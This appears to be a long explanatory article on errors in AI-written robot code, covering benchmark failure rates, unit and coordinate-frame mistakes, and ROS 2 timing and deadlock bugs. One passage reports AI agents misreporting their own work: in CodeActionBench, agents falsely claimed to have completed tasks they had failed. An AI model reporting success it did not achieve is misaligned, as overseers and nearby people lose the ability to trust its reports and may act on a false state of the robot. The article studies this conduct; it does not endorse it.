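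The AI-generated program moved the robot into position behind the ball but could not control the ball well enough to knock it back. The human teams' programs had also failed at this, although a colleague with more robotics experience later wrote one that worked. Connecting to a sensor mostly requires finding the right interface and calling it correctly, and the programmer sees at once whether data arrives, but to control a rolling ball, a program must keep measuring and correcting its own errors while the robot moves.

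The experiment also has limits. Anthropic was testing its own model, it ran three trials, and the human competitors were beginners. None of the tasks involved low-level control of the robot's legs.

### Why the rates differ so much

Four of the studies ran the same tasks under two sets of conditions, so their results give a better idea of what affects failure rates than comparisons between studies do.

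| Study, tasks and model | Harder condition | Easier condition |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: ROS conversion, Claude Opus 4.6 | One attempt: 11% | Three rounds of repair: 49% |
| Ge and colleagues: five simulated tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Program written in advance: 24% | New decision after each motion: 56% |
| Chen, Zhu and colleagues: five simulated tasks, Claude Opus 5 at high effort | First program: 41% | Two rounds of feedback: 81% |
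| Wang, Lyu and colleagues: 90 simulated puzzles, GPT-6 Astra | Camera images, one attempt: 43% | Exact state, with resets: 86% |

In every row, the success rate was about twice as high or more in the easier condition. The first three rows show the effect of feedback.

The last row combines feedback with better information. The puzzles involve tight spaces, such as separating interlocked parts or threading a rope through holes. In the easier condition, the agent could read the exact position and shape of every part and rehearse in the simulator before submitting a motion. Wang, Lyu and colleagues took 15 puzzles that GPT-6 Astra had solved in this condition but failed from camera images, and tested the effect of restoring object positions, part shapes, or both. Positions added 4 percentage points and shapes added 13. Both together added 36, raising success from 24% to 60%. The model could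 often work out the motion once it knew the geometry. A program on a real robot must get the geometry from its sensors, so a score that depends on the simulator's exact state overstates how well the same agent would do on a real robot.

Failure rates also depend on the task. On held-out tests after feedback, eight of the ten model settings that Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared meshed gears every time, but none packed a syringe into a container more than 60% of the time. ROSTrans requires code that fits an existing system exactly, including the reply a service must give, whereas in *Project Fetch* any program that got data from the camera was enough.

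Failure rates also depend heavily on the model's age, and two of the headline figures are now dated. The models in *CaP-X* date from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the two strongest models in ROSTrans. The 10.9% fairly describes first drafts by those models, but it is a poor estimate of how often a current agent would fail at the same work after running its own code.

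### What a fair comparison with people requires

A fair experiment would give people and models the same tasks, functions, documentation, sensor data and chances to run and correct their code, and would hide the scoring tests from both. The people should resemble those who would otherwise do the work, since beating beginners is weak evidence that a model could replace an experienced robotics engineer. Each finished program should run many times, because one success may be luck. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) meets this last requirement. Claude Opus 5.5 develops a program for each of eight tasks, and the researchers then freeze each program and run it 30 times on real arms, separately from the development trials.

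*CaP-X* gives people and models the same tasks and functions, but in the headline comparison only the people debugged their code. Fu and colleagues wrote the human scripts themselves. Seven of them, each with at least two years' experience programming robots, debugged their scripts until they averaged 88.5%, a figure they call a near-upper bound. The models wrote one program without running it, so some of the gap comes from comparing debugged scripts with first drafts.

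In the study by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, the models could revise their programs. Claude Opus 5 at high effort reached an 81% success rate after two rounds of feedback, compared with 82% for human-written programs, but the results varied widely by task. Opus 5 succeeded 76% of the time at routing a cable, where the human-written programs succeeded 47% of the time, and 45% of the time at packing a syringe, where they succeeded 90% of the time.

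Packing the syringe means carrying a 150-millimetre object through a 55-millimetre opening without hitting anything. The human-written program treated the syringe as part of the moving arm when planning a path around obstacles. When agents had no task-specific functions from human experts, none built an equivalent collision model, and 17 of their 19 first programs carried or released the syringe flat across the opening. Feedback led many agents to add fixed heights and clearances, which can work in the scene where the agent found them but fail with a taller container.

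The agents had those expert functions in the 81% result. New code made up 24% of the lines in the first programs written by Opus 5 at extra-high effort, and between 4% and 7% in those written by GPT-6 Astra and three other models. These scores are for models building on tested human code, as they would in many companies, so they don't measure the success rate of robot software written from scratch.

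*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) measures how often accepted code changes later turn out to contain bugs. It compares 2,275 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from five coding agents with 2,275 from people, all accepted by the maintainers of popular open-source Python projects. The researchers traced the code repaired in later bug fixes back to the change that had introduced the fault, and divided each project's period of agent use into quarters. In every quarter, a slightly smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of people's had introduced a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter, and even there it was tiny.

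This is reasonable evidence that agent code which has passed review is about as reliable as human code in ordinary Python projects, but it has several weaknesses. In an earlier evaluation, the software that traces bugs to their origin had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67, meaning that most of the changes it flagged had not caused the bug, and it missed a third of those that had. If such errors affect both groups equally, they make a real difference look smaller. The agents also tended to get repetitive, well-defined work. Maintainers had already rejected 2,135 of the agents' 9,428 closed pull requests, or 23%, compared with about 15% for people, so the comparison excludes the worst agent code.

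These results are hard to apply to robots. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues did not select robotics projects, and much robot software is written in C++. Most importantly, someone decided to accept each change they studied, whereas in code as policy the program often runs on the robot arm without anyone approving it first.

### Failure to finish a task is a poor measure of danger

Many failures of generated code, like many human-written bugs, never move the robot. Of the 2,983 attempts in ROSTrans that did not pass, 1,767 (59%) produced no usable set of files, failed to build, or stopped at a missing module or a Python import or syntax error. Most of these would have left a real robot's motors still. The 1,034 attempts in which the node started and did the wrong thing are fewer but deserve more attention.

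A successful run can still be dangerous. If an arm swung past someone's head at full speed and then delivered the cup to the right place, most of these benchmarks would record a success. Ilie and colleagues report that a runaway robot dog almost rammed into one of the human teams in the first *Project Fetch* experiment, which the teams' completion times would not show.

*RoboARC* partly measures dangerous behavior, because in some puzzles an attempt fails if the robot makes a forbidden contact or drops a part. But the headline score doesn't distinguish these failures from others, so an agent that breaks something gets the same score as one that gives up. A measure of danger would record how often the robot hits something unexpectedly, how hard it hits, and how fast it moves when a person could be within reach.

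A count of failures should also include false reports of success. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu and colleagues asked the agents to say at the end whether they had completed the task, and compared the answer with a hidden check. GPT-6 Astra wrongly reported success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 13 of 38 with one version of the agent software and 11 of 41 with another. If a robot reports that it has put down a heavy part that is still hanging from the gripper, the next program may open the fingers, or a person may reach underneath.

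## Errors of units, signs and coordinate frames

Some programs start normally and then move the robot wrongly because the code that produces a number and the code that uses it follow different conventions. A unit error gets the scale wrong, as when a program passes degrees to a function that takes radians, or millimetres to one that takes metres. A sign or axis error reverses a direction or swaps two axes, so the arm goes left instead of right. A frame error applies a correct number in the correct unit from the wrong origin or along the wrong axes, such as the camera's instead of the arm base's.

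In an invented Python interface, all three look like ordinary code:

```python
base.turn(30)                # turn() expects radians; the programmer meant degrees
arm.move_to(x, -y, z)        # the minus sign does not belong there
arm.move_to(*cup_in_camera)  # move_to() expects a position measured from the base
```

Python runs these lines, and a C++ compiler would accept their equivalents, because the types do not record what a number measures. The compiler accepts a steering angle in place of a turning rate for the same reason. ROS adds conventions (metres, radians) and a text field that names the frame of a position, but the compiler checks neither. Some languages and libraries do track units, but programmers must label every variable that has a unit, and few do. *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* (Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum, 2017) examined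 213 ROS systems and found only three that used Boost's unit library for C++.

### A turn of 30 degrees

Suppose a program is meant to turn a mobile robot by 30 degrees but passes 30 to a function that expects radians. A full turn is 2π radians, so the program commands 30 / 2π ≈ 4.77 turns, or four full turns and another 279 degrees.

The robot's next move depends on the receiving code. A base that adds up its rotation spins almost five times. Many controllers first reduce an angle to the range from −180 to 180 degrees, which converts 279 to −81, so the robot turns 81 degrees the wrong way. An engineer who sees this may well look for a stray minus sign. The controller for an arm joint with a limited range will probably reject the same number.

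The opposite mistake is to pass 0.52 radians to a function that expects degrees. The robot turns by about half a degree and seems not to respond. Too small a movement can also do damage. If a script lifts the gripper by 0.10, meaning metres, before moving it sideways, but the interface takes millimetres, the gripper rises only a tenth of a millimetre and hits whatever is in its way on the table.

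Errors by a factor of 57 or 1,000 usually show up on the first run, but smaller ones can go unnoticed for weeks. *Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a prizewinning entry in a 2026 robotics competition, describes an error caused by a change between two releases of LeRobot, an open-source robot-learning library. The default reading for five joints of an arm switched to degrees from a scale of −100 to 100. Most of the joints move through about 200 degrees, so the two scales look almost the same on a screen, but confusing them skews every joint by roughly 10%. The paper reports that most of the entry's real data and training used the wrong scale, and that its author found the mistake two days before the deadline.

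### A cup in the camera's frame

For the frame error, return to the cup under an overhead camera. The camera hangs 80 cm above the table and 50 cm in front of the arm's base, with the top of the image pointing away from the base. In the base frame, x points forward, y left and z up, starting at table height. In the camera frame, z points out of the lens, as before, while x points right in the image and y down it. The conversion, called a transform, is

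x_base = 0.50 − y_cam
y_base = −x_cam
z_base = 0.80 − z_cam

The general conversion from camera coordinates to base coordinates is p_base = R · p_cam + t, where R is a rotation that lines up the axes and t is the camera's position in the base frame.

A cup is at (0.10, 0.05, 0.75) metres in the camera's frame. In the robot's base frame it is at (0.45, −0.10, 0.05), which is 45 cm in front of the base, 10 cm to the right and 5 cm above the table. A program that omits the transform between the two frames sends the arm to a point 10 cm in front, 5 cm to the left and 75 cm up. The arm misses the cup by √(35² + 15² + 70²), or about 80 cm, and swings upward when anyone watching expects it to reach down.

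A robot that applies the transform twice misses by the same 80 cm as one that skips it, because rotating and shifting two points does not change the distance between them. Applying it twice is an easy mistake when two programs each convert the position in case the other has not.

A sign error in the same code is harder to notice. If the programmer drops the minus sign in the second line, the gripper goes 10 cm to the left instead of 10 cm to the right and misses the cup by 20 cm. The gripper still reaches a cup straight in front of the base, so a test with the cup in the middle of the table passes.

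*PhysFrame* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021) reports up to 81 coordinate frames on a simple commercial robot. It also points out that ROS's terminology can be misleading. Developers speak of a transform from the parent frame to the child frame, for example from the map to the robot, but the transform converts positions from the child's frame into the parent's.

### Unit mismatches in human-written code

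Ore and colleagues built Phriky-Units, a tool that checks units in C++ code without asking programmers to label anything. The fields of ROS's standard messages have documented units, so the researchers spent three or four days listing the units of 246 message fields and function results. The tool carries these units through the code's assignments and arithmetic, so dividing metres by seconds gives metres per second. It reports a mismatch if the code adds or compares values with different units, or assigns values with different units to the same variable.

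In one report, the code that calculated a robot's distance to its goal squared one of the two position errors but not the other, so it added square metres to metres. The developers fixed the mistake as soon as the researchers asked.

Each report has a confidence level, because a bare constant such as 10000 may or may not have a unit. Ore and colleagues checked the reports by hand and judged 6 of the 46 high-confidence reports (13%) and 107 of the 171 low-confidence ones (63%) to be false positives. The number of mismatches the tool missed is unknown.

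A larger scan with the same tool covered 5.9 million lines of C++ in 3,484 repositories, though much of the code was duplicated. It flagged 357 mismatches in 211 repositories (6%). If the accuracy rate for high-confidence warnings holds here too, about 310 are real. Three quarters of the flagged mismatches were variables assigned values in more than one unit. The ROS velocity message was involved in 41% of the mismatches, and programmers often used it to store something else, such as a heading in the turning-rate field.

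The tool can only follow units that begin in a standard message. Its successor, Phys, also uses hints from variable names, which it combines as probabilities. In *Phys*, Kate, Ore and colleagues (2018) demonstrate it on code for a wheeled robot. A variable name containing "Speed" suggests metres per second, and several assignments support the guess. Phys calculates a probability of 0.81 that the code subtracts a speed in metres per second from a wheel's rotation rate. This error makes the wheels turn in the right direction but at the wrong speed, and the size of the discrepancy depends on the wheel's radius. Kate and colleagues warn that engineers tend to blame the motor controller for such behaviour and make it more sensitive, which can make the robot unstable.

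Code can contain a real unit mismatch without having a bug. *Is it a Bug?* (Canelas, Tabor and colleagues, 2024) examined 180 mismatches reported by Phys and found that only a minority were plain programming errors. Many were deliberate. For example, in a robot that steers by driving its two wheels at different speeds, the left wheel's speed is v − ωb/2, where v is the forward speed, ω the turning rate and b the distance between the wheels. Programmers often write v − ω and adjust the scale elsewhere. The units clash, but the robot may still drive well. A simple controller that sets a turning rate in proportion to an angle also looks like a mismatch unless the tool accounts for the multiplier's unit.

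One of the real errors in that collection was a single wrong letter. A program calculated both the change in heading (`dth`) and the turning rate (`vth`), then published the change in the field for the rate. At 50 cycles a second, the published value would be a fiftieth of the true one. A controller that relied on it would underestimate how fast the robot was turning and might turn it harder. Canelas and colleagues note that this kind of mistake can make a heavy robot turn sharply without warning.

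### Checking frames and scale

Phriky-Units and Phys treat centimetres and metres the same because both are lengths. They also treat a position measured from the camera the same as one measured from the base. They would therefore miss the 80 cm error above and any mix-up between millimetres and metres.

PhysFrame covers part of this gap for ROS. It treats the frame as part of a variable's type and works out how each rotation in the code rearranges the axes. In one project, code connecting a camera-based mapping system to ROS converted ROS's axes (forward, left, up) to the mapping system's (right, down, forward) and never converted back. PhysFrame multiplied the rotations together, compared the result with the axes that ROS prescribes for the two frames, and reported the mismatch.

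Most of the tool's findings were less serious. Of the 154 reports that Kate and colleagues confirmed, 92 concerned messages in which the programmer had forgotten to fill in the frame label. Only eight concerned incorrect transforms, and another nine reports of incorrect transforms were false alarms. So the tool is least reliable on the errors most likely to send an arm to the wrong place. It also handles only right-angle rotations of the axes, and cannot check whether a camera is mounted at the position given in the code.

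For drones, SA4U tracks both unit scale and coordinate frame. It takes units from the definition files of MAVLink, the protocol that connects a drone to its ground station. MAVLink gives distances in metres in over 450 message fields and in centimetres in 35 others. SA4U also flies the drone in simulation and compares the program's variables with the simulated motion. For example, a variable that always equals 100 times the altitude in metres must be in centimetres.

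*SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a unit error in an obstacle check from the ArduPilot autopilot. The code took a vertical gap in centimetres and subtracted the distance, in metres, that the drone would close in a given time. With a gap of 3 metres and a closing distance of 2 metres, it would compute 300 − 2 = 298 centimetres of clearance instead of 1 metre. The firmware could therefore fail to detect that the drone would pass too close.

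SA4U found 14 previously unknown errors in ArduPilot and PX4, at least 12 of which involved coordinate frames. Most spanned more than one function. Taylor and colleagues suggest that simple manual tests tend to expose mistakes within one function, while the units a function expects from its callers often go undocumented. They also cite an earlier study in which unit and frame errors made up over 10% of drone firmware bugs, and more than 30% of those errors caused crashes.

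| Tool | Code behind the hand-checked reports | Correct reports | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phriky-Units | 213 ROS systems, high-confidence reports | 40 of 46 (87%) | Scale, frames, values that never touch a standard message |
| Phys | 60 ROS files in which it had reported something | 156 of 190 (82%) | Scale, frames, variables with misleading names |
| PhysFrame | 180 ROS projects | 154 of 190 (81%) | Units, rotations other than right angles, wrong mounting positions |
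| SA4U | Five random files from ArduPilot and PX4 | 20 of 32 (63%) | Variables whose unit it cannot infer, or infers wrongly |

The percentages measure how often each tool's reports were correct, not the share of all errors it finds. The closest thing to a measure of that share is a small test in which SA4U detected five of six known drone bugs.

### Evidence from generated code

*Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, published in November 2026, sorts the failures of 13 models into four types, one of which covers errors in code that computes positions and orientations. It reports that earlier models in Alibaba's Qwen series frequently reversed transforms or mixed up two ways of writing an orientation, and that such errors affected between 47% and 82% of the calculations these models ran, depending on the group of models.

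Code can get an orientation wrong by misreading the order of the numbers in a quaternion, a set of four numbers that describes a rotation. Some software puts the number called w first and some puts it last, so "no rotation" is (1, 0, 0, 0) with w first and (0, 0, 0, 1) with w last. Code that reads (1, 0, 0, 0) as if w came last gets a half turn about the x axis, so a gripper that should keep its orientation turns upside down.

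These rates are very high, but they belong to older models and come without a human baseline.

The other robotics evidence consists of single cases. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), a language model wrote and revised a program for stacking objects. After the sixth revision, it concluded that its controller changes had made the arm settle faster, but that the placement was still consistently 5 to 8 cm off, more than tuning could explain. It traced the error to the formula that turns a camera pixel into a position, which used the wrong camera convention. The paper attributes the diagnosis to the model's access to both the images and the code.

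People working with a model do not always find such errors directly. In Anthropic's robot-dog experiment, the team with Claude had a nearly finished program for plotting the robot's position, except that its coordinates were flipped. Ilie and colleagues report that the team tried a different approach, failed with it, and only then returned to fix the original program.

*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) tested models on a competition problem in planning spacecraft trajectories and took 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's initial programs through up to 20 rounds of debugging. Inconsistent units and coordinate systems were the most critical and widespread source of error, including kilometres mixed with metres and days with seconds. The models rarely printed intermediate values to find the cause. When a program passed a distance in astronomical units to a routine that expected kilometres, the routine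 found no solution, and the models often responded by widening the launch window. This left the unit error in place, so repeated attempts also failed.

### Known conventions and unstated ones

There is a reasonable case that models should make fewer of these errors than people, because ROS's conventions appear in a great deal of public documentation and code, and a model has probably seen them more often than any single engineer has. People do make such errors. For example, *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi, 2026) gives the starting heading of its simulated robot as "40 rad", which is more than six full turns and presumably should be 40 degrees.

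The same paper also makes the opposing case that prompts often leave out unit conversions and other hardware details, and models fill the gaps with assumptions that do not hold. Tripathi and colleagues offer this as an explanation but do not measure it. *Enhancing Reasoning to Adapt Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Applications* (2025) shows the pattern in chip design, where models were asked to draw shapes measured in millimetres with a library whose default unit is the micrometre. Some ignored the requested unit. Others tried to convert but guessed the default. Llama models tended to assume millimetres, Claude models sometimes nanometres and GPT-4o occasionally metres. Assuming millimetres makes a 10-millimetre square a thousand times too small, and assuming nanometres makes it a thousand times too large, though the code would look tidy in both cases.

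The library's default unit was documented, so newer models, or models that read the documentation first, should get it right more often. Much of what robot code depends on is undocumented, such as the position of a camera on a particular bench or a colleague's decision to store a heading in an unused message field. LeRobot's change of scale falls between these cases, because a model trained before the new release would have learned the old convention well and would use it with no sign of doubt. Better models will probably make fewer mistakes with published conventions, but mistakes about the particular robot will continue until someone supplies the missing fact or the program measures it.

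One remedy is to have ordinary code do the conversions instead of the model. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a system in which a model reads values from published graphs. When the model was partly responsible for conversion, a square root could be taken twice or not at all, which produced errors of about eight orders of magnitude. The designers then required the model to name the quantity and return the numbers exactly as plotted, and ordinary code converted them once. Because the model could still convert a value unasked, the system also rejects magnitudes that are implausible for the named quantity. The paper reports that the remaining error on the same graph was about 10%. Similarly, a robot's model could return a position with the name of its frame and leave the transform to tested code. A plausibility check would detect a cup reported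 75 cm above the table, but not one reported 20 cm too far to the left.

The four checkers currently offer little help with code as policy, since they all analyse C or C++ and most such programs are in Python. A model can write the labels that a unit library needs along with the code, which weakens the old objection that labelling every variable takes too much work. If the model labels a value wrongly, that label will often conflict with another and stop the program before the robot moves, but a wrong guess applied consistently throughout the program would still pass.

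## Timing and concurrency errors

A position in the right unit and frame can still be wrong by the time the robot acts on it. In a timing error, the program computes the right value but delivers it too late or at the wrong rate. In a concurrency error, the result is wrong because of the order in which parts of the program ran. The best-known concurrency errors are race conditions and deadlocks. In a deadlock, parts of the program wait for one another and none can proceed.

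Timing and concurrency errors depend on conditions outside the source code, such as the speed of the robot's computer, the other programs running on it and when each message arrives. A program can therefore work on a developer's workstation and fail on the robot.

### How ROS 2 decides which callback runs next

In ROS 2, the executor calls a node's callbacks. By default it has one thread, so it runs one callback at a time. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the executor collects the callbacks that are ready into a batch, runs each one to the end, and checks for more only after the batch is finished. It never interrupts a callback to run a more urgent one. A callback that becomes ready just after a check has to wait for the whole batch to finish. Each batch contains a callback at most once, no matter how many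 messages are waiting for it.

These rules can starve a control loop. Suppose a wheeled robot uses this node to follow a person:

```python
class PersonFollower(Node):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__("person_follower")
        self.person = None
        self.cmd = self.create_publisher(Twist, "cmd_vel", 10)
        self.create_subscription(Image, "camera", self.on_image, 10)
        self.create_timer(0.02, self.control)    # 50 times a second

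    def on_image(self, msg):
        self.person = find_person(msg)           # slow

    def control(self):
        self.cmd.publish(steer_towards(self.person))
```

The camera delivers ten images a second. On a workstation with a fast graphics card, `find_person` might take 5 milliseconds, and the node works. On the robot's own computer it takes 300 milliseconds, which is longer than the 100 milliseconds between images.

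| Time | What the node does |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | Runs `control` and publishes a command |
| 5 ms | Receives an image and starts `on_image` |
| 20 to 300 ms | Should run `control` 15 times, but is still in `on_image` |
| 305 ms | Finishes `on_image` and can run `control` once |

More images have arrived in the meantime, so `on_image` soon starts again, and `control` runs about three times a second instead of 50. Between commands, the wheels keep turning at the last commanded speed unless a watchdog stops them.

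The queue adds a less obvious delay. The 10 at the end of the subscription line is the queue length, so up to ten images can wait. The camera delivers ten a second and the node handles about three, so the queue is always full and the next image is almost a second old. By the time `find_person` has finished, the image is up to 1.3 seconds old, and the robot steers towards where the person was when it was taken. With a queue of one, the image would be at most about 0.4 seconds old. Casini and colleagues report a 2024 proof that, for simple chains of callbacks in which new data overwrites old, a queue of one at the first callback gives the shortest end-to-end delay. ROS's examples use 10, so people and language models are both likely to copy it.

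The executor's rules also give a rough limit on how late a callback can be. Let C₁ to Cₙ be the longest times that the callbacks on one thread can take, and assume that the operating system never interrupts the thread. A callback that just misses a check waits for the current batch, which lasts at most C₁ + … + Cₙ. It may then come last in the next batch. So it finishes within

2 · (C₁ + … + Cₙ).

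If `on_image` takes 300 milliseconds and `control` takes 1, the limit is 602 milliseconds, although the programmer asked for a command every 20.

The wait is shorter if timers go first in each batch, but whether they do depends on the ROS 2 release. Casini and colleagues describe timers as going first in the releases from 2020 to 2024, and a later release as moving towards first come, first served. But according to the *Executors* page of the ROS 2 documentation, timers had already lost their priority in an earlier release, Eloquent. A programmer is safer assuming no order. The same page says that the standard executors are unsuitable for real-time applications. It also describes a new executor, available from the 2026 Lyrical Luth release, that handles events in order of arrival and uses 10 to 15% less processor time. Its event queue has no maximum length, so the backlog can keep growing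 in an overloaded node.

### A repair that does nothing, and one that adds a race

One repair is to switch to the multi-threaded executor, which can run several callbacks at once, and put `on_image` and `control` into separate callback groups. Switching the executor alone changes nothing because ROS 2 puts all of a node's callbacks into one group by default, and callbacks in that group cannot run in parallel, according to the ROS 2 documentation's *Using Callback Groups* guide.

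In Python, image processing may still delay the control callbacks even when they run in separate threads, because the standard interpreter lets only one thread execute Python code at a time. Moving the image processing to a separate process is safer. In C++, the programmer can also give the control callbacks their own executor and thread. *Message Flow Analysis with Complex Causal Links for Distributed ROS 2 Systems* (2022) notes that the operating system can then give each thread a different priority.

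Running the callbacks in parallel makes a race condition possible. Suppose `on_image` stored the person's position as two numbers, first `self.x` and then `self.y`, and the person moved from (2, 1) to (1, −1). If `control` runs between the two assignments, it reads (1, 1) and steers towards a place where the person has never been. The single thread had prevented this. `PersonFollower` avoids the problem by storing the whole result in one assignment, but someone who later splits that line in two would have no reason to suspect that the change could introduce a race condition.

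### A reply that can never arrive

ROS 2 nodes can also request a service from one another and wait for the reply. Doing so inside a callback can freeze the node. In this invented example, a node starts an arm and is also supposed to stop it when someone comes close:

```python
def on_start(self, msg):
    self.arm.call(StartMotion.Request())    # waits for the reply
    self.get_logger().info("arm started")   # never runs

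def on_person_near(self, msg):
    self.stop_arm()                         # never runs again
```

The `call` function waits until the reply arrives, but the executor can't process the reply because its only thread is waiting inside `on_start`. The arm's node has already received the request, so the arm starts moving while the node that should stop it is deadlocked.

The problem produces no warning or exception, nothing unusual in the stack trace, and no failed call, according to the ROS 2 documentation's *Synchronous vs. asynchronous service clients* guide. The guide recommends `call_async`, which returns immediately and lets the program collect the reply later. C++ has only the asynchronous version, but a C++ programmer can cause the same problem by waiting for its result inside a callback.

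The callback-group guide has a worked example in which a timer requests a service once a second. The server logged that it received the first request and responded, but the client logged nothing after the request until the user shut the program down 25 seconds later. The node froze even though its multi-threaded executor had spare threads. The timer and the client belonged to the same default group, so the node could not process the reply while the timer's callback was running. The two must be in different groups, or in one that allows parallel callbacks. Moving both to a new group of the same kind does not help.

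People also make this mistake in code they write by hand. In *Synchronous request to service in callback results in deadlock*, a post on the ROS forum, a developer complained that it is "a very easy mistake to make" and that only a comment in the library's code warned against it. A language model may be prone to it too, because in ordinary Python a function that waits for an answer is harmless. The ROS 2 documentation's tutorial *Writing an async node with asyncio (Python)*, written for the development version, introduces a more forgiving type of node, in which a callback can wait for a reply without blocking the others.

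### What a delay costs

A robot that has to stop for an obstacle keeps moving at full speed until it reacts, and then it brakes. If v is its speed, t its reaction time and a its deceleration, the stopping distance is

d = v·t + v² / (2a).

A robot moving at 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, needs 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 metres to stop. If its sensor data is a further half second old, this distance nearly doubles to 1.05 metres, even though the brakes and the obstacle detector work as before.

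The same formula gives the stopping distance for `PersonFollower`. With a queue size of 10, images can be up to 1.3 seconds old, and the robot needs up to 1.55 metres to stop, assuming no other delays. A queue size of 1 reduces this to 0.65 metres. If a person stops one metre ahead, the robot may hit them because the queue size was set to 10 instead of 1.

Delay also makes control loops less stable. A loop measures an error and corrects it, but a correction that arrives late enough pushes in the wrong direction. Phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that a loop can tolerate at its crossover frequency (where its gain is one) before its corrections amplify an oscillation instead of damping it. If ω is that frequency in radians per second, a delay of τ seconds reduces the margin by ωτ radians. At 20 radians per second, or about three cycles a second, a delay of 20 milliseconds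 reduces the margin by 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees. Engineers commonly design for a margin of 45 to 60 degrees, so this delay uses up about 40 to 50 percent of it. At the same frequency, a delay of 50 milliseconds reduces the margin by 57 degrees, which is enough to make a loop designed for 45 degrees oscillate more and more widely.

A loop that runs too slowly has the same problem, because it holds each command until the next one, which adds an average delay of half a cycle. At 50 cycles a second, that delay is 10 milliseconds. `PersonFollower` runs at roughly three cycles a second, so its delay is about 150 milliseconds, which would add 172 degrees of phase lag at 20 radians per second.

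Running at the wrong rate can also corrupt the calculation itself. A program that estimates speed often divides the change in position by the time between cycles, and a programmer may write that time as a constant:

```python
speed = (x - self.last_x) / 0.02
```

Some code estimates speed by dividing the change in position by a fixed interval of 0.02 seconds. If a slow callback stretches one interval to 0.3 seconds, the estimate is 15 times too large. A robot moving at 0.2 metres per second appears to be moving at 3 metres per second, and a controller that uses this estimate brakes hard or reverses. Dividing by the measured interval removes the error. Checks of units or frames would not catch the fixed value, because 0.02 seconds has the right units and was correct when the programmer wrote it.

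### Evidence from human-written code

Much of what researchers know about delays in ROS 2 comes from response-time analysis, which calculates the longest possible delay instead of measuring typical ones. *Timing Analysis and Priority-driven Enhancements of ROS 2 Multi-threaded Executors* (2024) defines the response time of a chain of callbacks as the time from the release of the first callback to the completion of the last. This response time can be longer than the interval between inputs, so a robot may receive its next image while still reacting to the previous one.

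Casini and three other researchers published the first such analysis for ROS 2 in 2019. It needs three inputs: the processor time the operating system guarantees to each executor, the most times each callback can become ready in a given period, and the longest time each callback can take. The method searches for the worst case within a stretch of uninterrupted work to find a limit on each callback's delay, then adds the limits along the chain from sensor to motor. If the inputs are right, the actual delay cannot exceed this total.

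To do this, the researchers had to work out how the executor behaved in ROS 2, which had come out in 2017. The official documentation's description of the executor is now based on their paper. The executor's behaviour has also changed between releases. Casini and colleagues cite experiments in which newer releases delayed timers far more than an older one did, so an upgrade can worsen a program's timing even if its code stays the same.

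Specialists have missed faults too. Two published analyses of the multi-threaded executor overlooked cases, later found by Teper and others, in which it could repeatedly postpone a low-priority callback. Each time the executor refreshed its list, new high-priority callbacks from the same group went ahead. Other researchers found that the delay in a standard ROS 2 component that combines messages from several sensors had no upper limit in some situations.

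Ordinary settings also have a large effect on delays. In one experiment on the software of an autonomous racing car, researchers used an optimiser to set which nodes shared an executor, how often timers fired and how nodes sent their messages. The longest measured delay fell by 19.8%, and the calculated limit on delay fell by up to 50.2%.

This research explains how delays arise in ROS 2, but not how often they cause problems in working robots. Bug studies don't help much to answer that, because rare timing faults often go unrecorded. Chen and colleagues do, however, conclude that the modular design of robot software makes synchronisation harder to manage. The analyses also assume that nodes are written in C++, whereas code as policy usually uses Python. Casini and colleagues consider C++ the better choice when timing is critical.

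### How well models write concurrent code

In *CONCUR*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models on 115 concurrent programming problems, 43 from a standard textbook and 72 variants. Each problem called for a short Java program with a small, fixed number of threads. The researchers compiled the answers and ran them under Java PathFinder, a model checker. Unlike an ordinary test, which runs a program once in a single thread order, the model checker works through the possible orders one after another, up to a limit on time and depth. An answer passed only if the checker found no fault in any order it tried.

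GPT-5 did best, solving 89 problems (77%) at the first attempt and 105 (91%) in at least one of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 78 at the first attempt and Gemini 3 Pro solved 76. GPT-5's errors included six race conditions, two deadlocks and two compilation errors. Opus 4.1's included seven race conditions, five deadlocks and one compilation error. CodeLlama, a much weaker model, had 88 compilation errors but only two race conditions and two deadlocks, because so few of its programs got past compilation. Programs for robot arms showed the same pattern.

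The pass rates are approximate. Four of GPT-5's recorded errors and 15 of Opus 4.1's were crashes or exhausted resources in the checker or its environment, which the programs may not have caused. However, the researchers found mistakes in nine of the 115 passing programs they read. The published error counts for GPT-5 add up to 22, although it failed 26 problems.

These models date from 2025, and current models would probably score higher. But none of the problems involves a robot. A textbook problem states that several threads will share the data, whereas a model asked for a robot that follows people has to work out from its knowledge of ROS 2 that the camera and the control loop share a thread. Zhao and colleagues' ROS conversion tasks are no substitute. Every service-client attempt failed, but Zhao and colleagues attribute the failures to missing packages and wrong replies and do not report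 deadlocks.

### What newer studies measured about timing

Two studies from late 2026 cover software for the small computers inside devices, which is closer to robot control. *RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) tested six models on 5,142 samples, using code from 15 open-source projects that include ArduPilot and ROS 2's navigation software. It scores newly written code mainly with CodeBLEU, which measures resemblance to a reference solution, and it does not measure real-time behaviour. *CONCUR* shows that CodeBLEU reveals little about whether concurrent code is correct. Mistral 7B scored 0.50 and GPT-5 scored 0.58, but Mistral solved three problems at the first attempt and GPT-5 solved 89.

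When a model translates a function from one operating system to another, *RealEmbedBench* runs the code against about three unit tests. GLM-4.7 had the highest average pass rate, at 78%. *RealEmbedBench* also examines 300 failed translations, some of which show how timing and concurrency faults get into code that looks reasonable.

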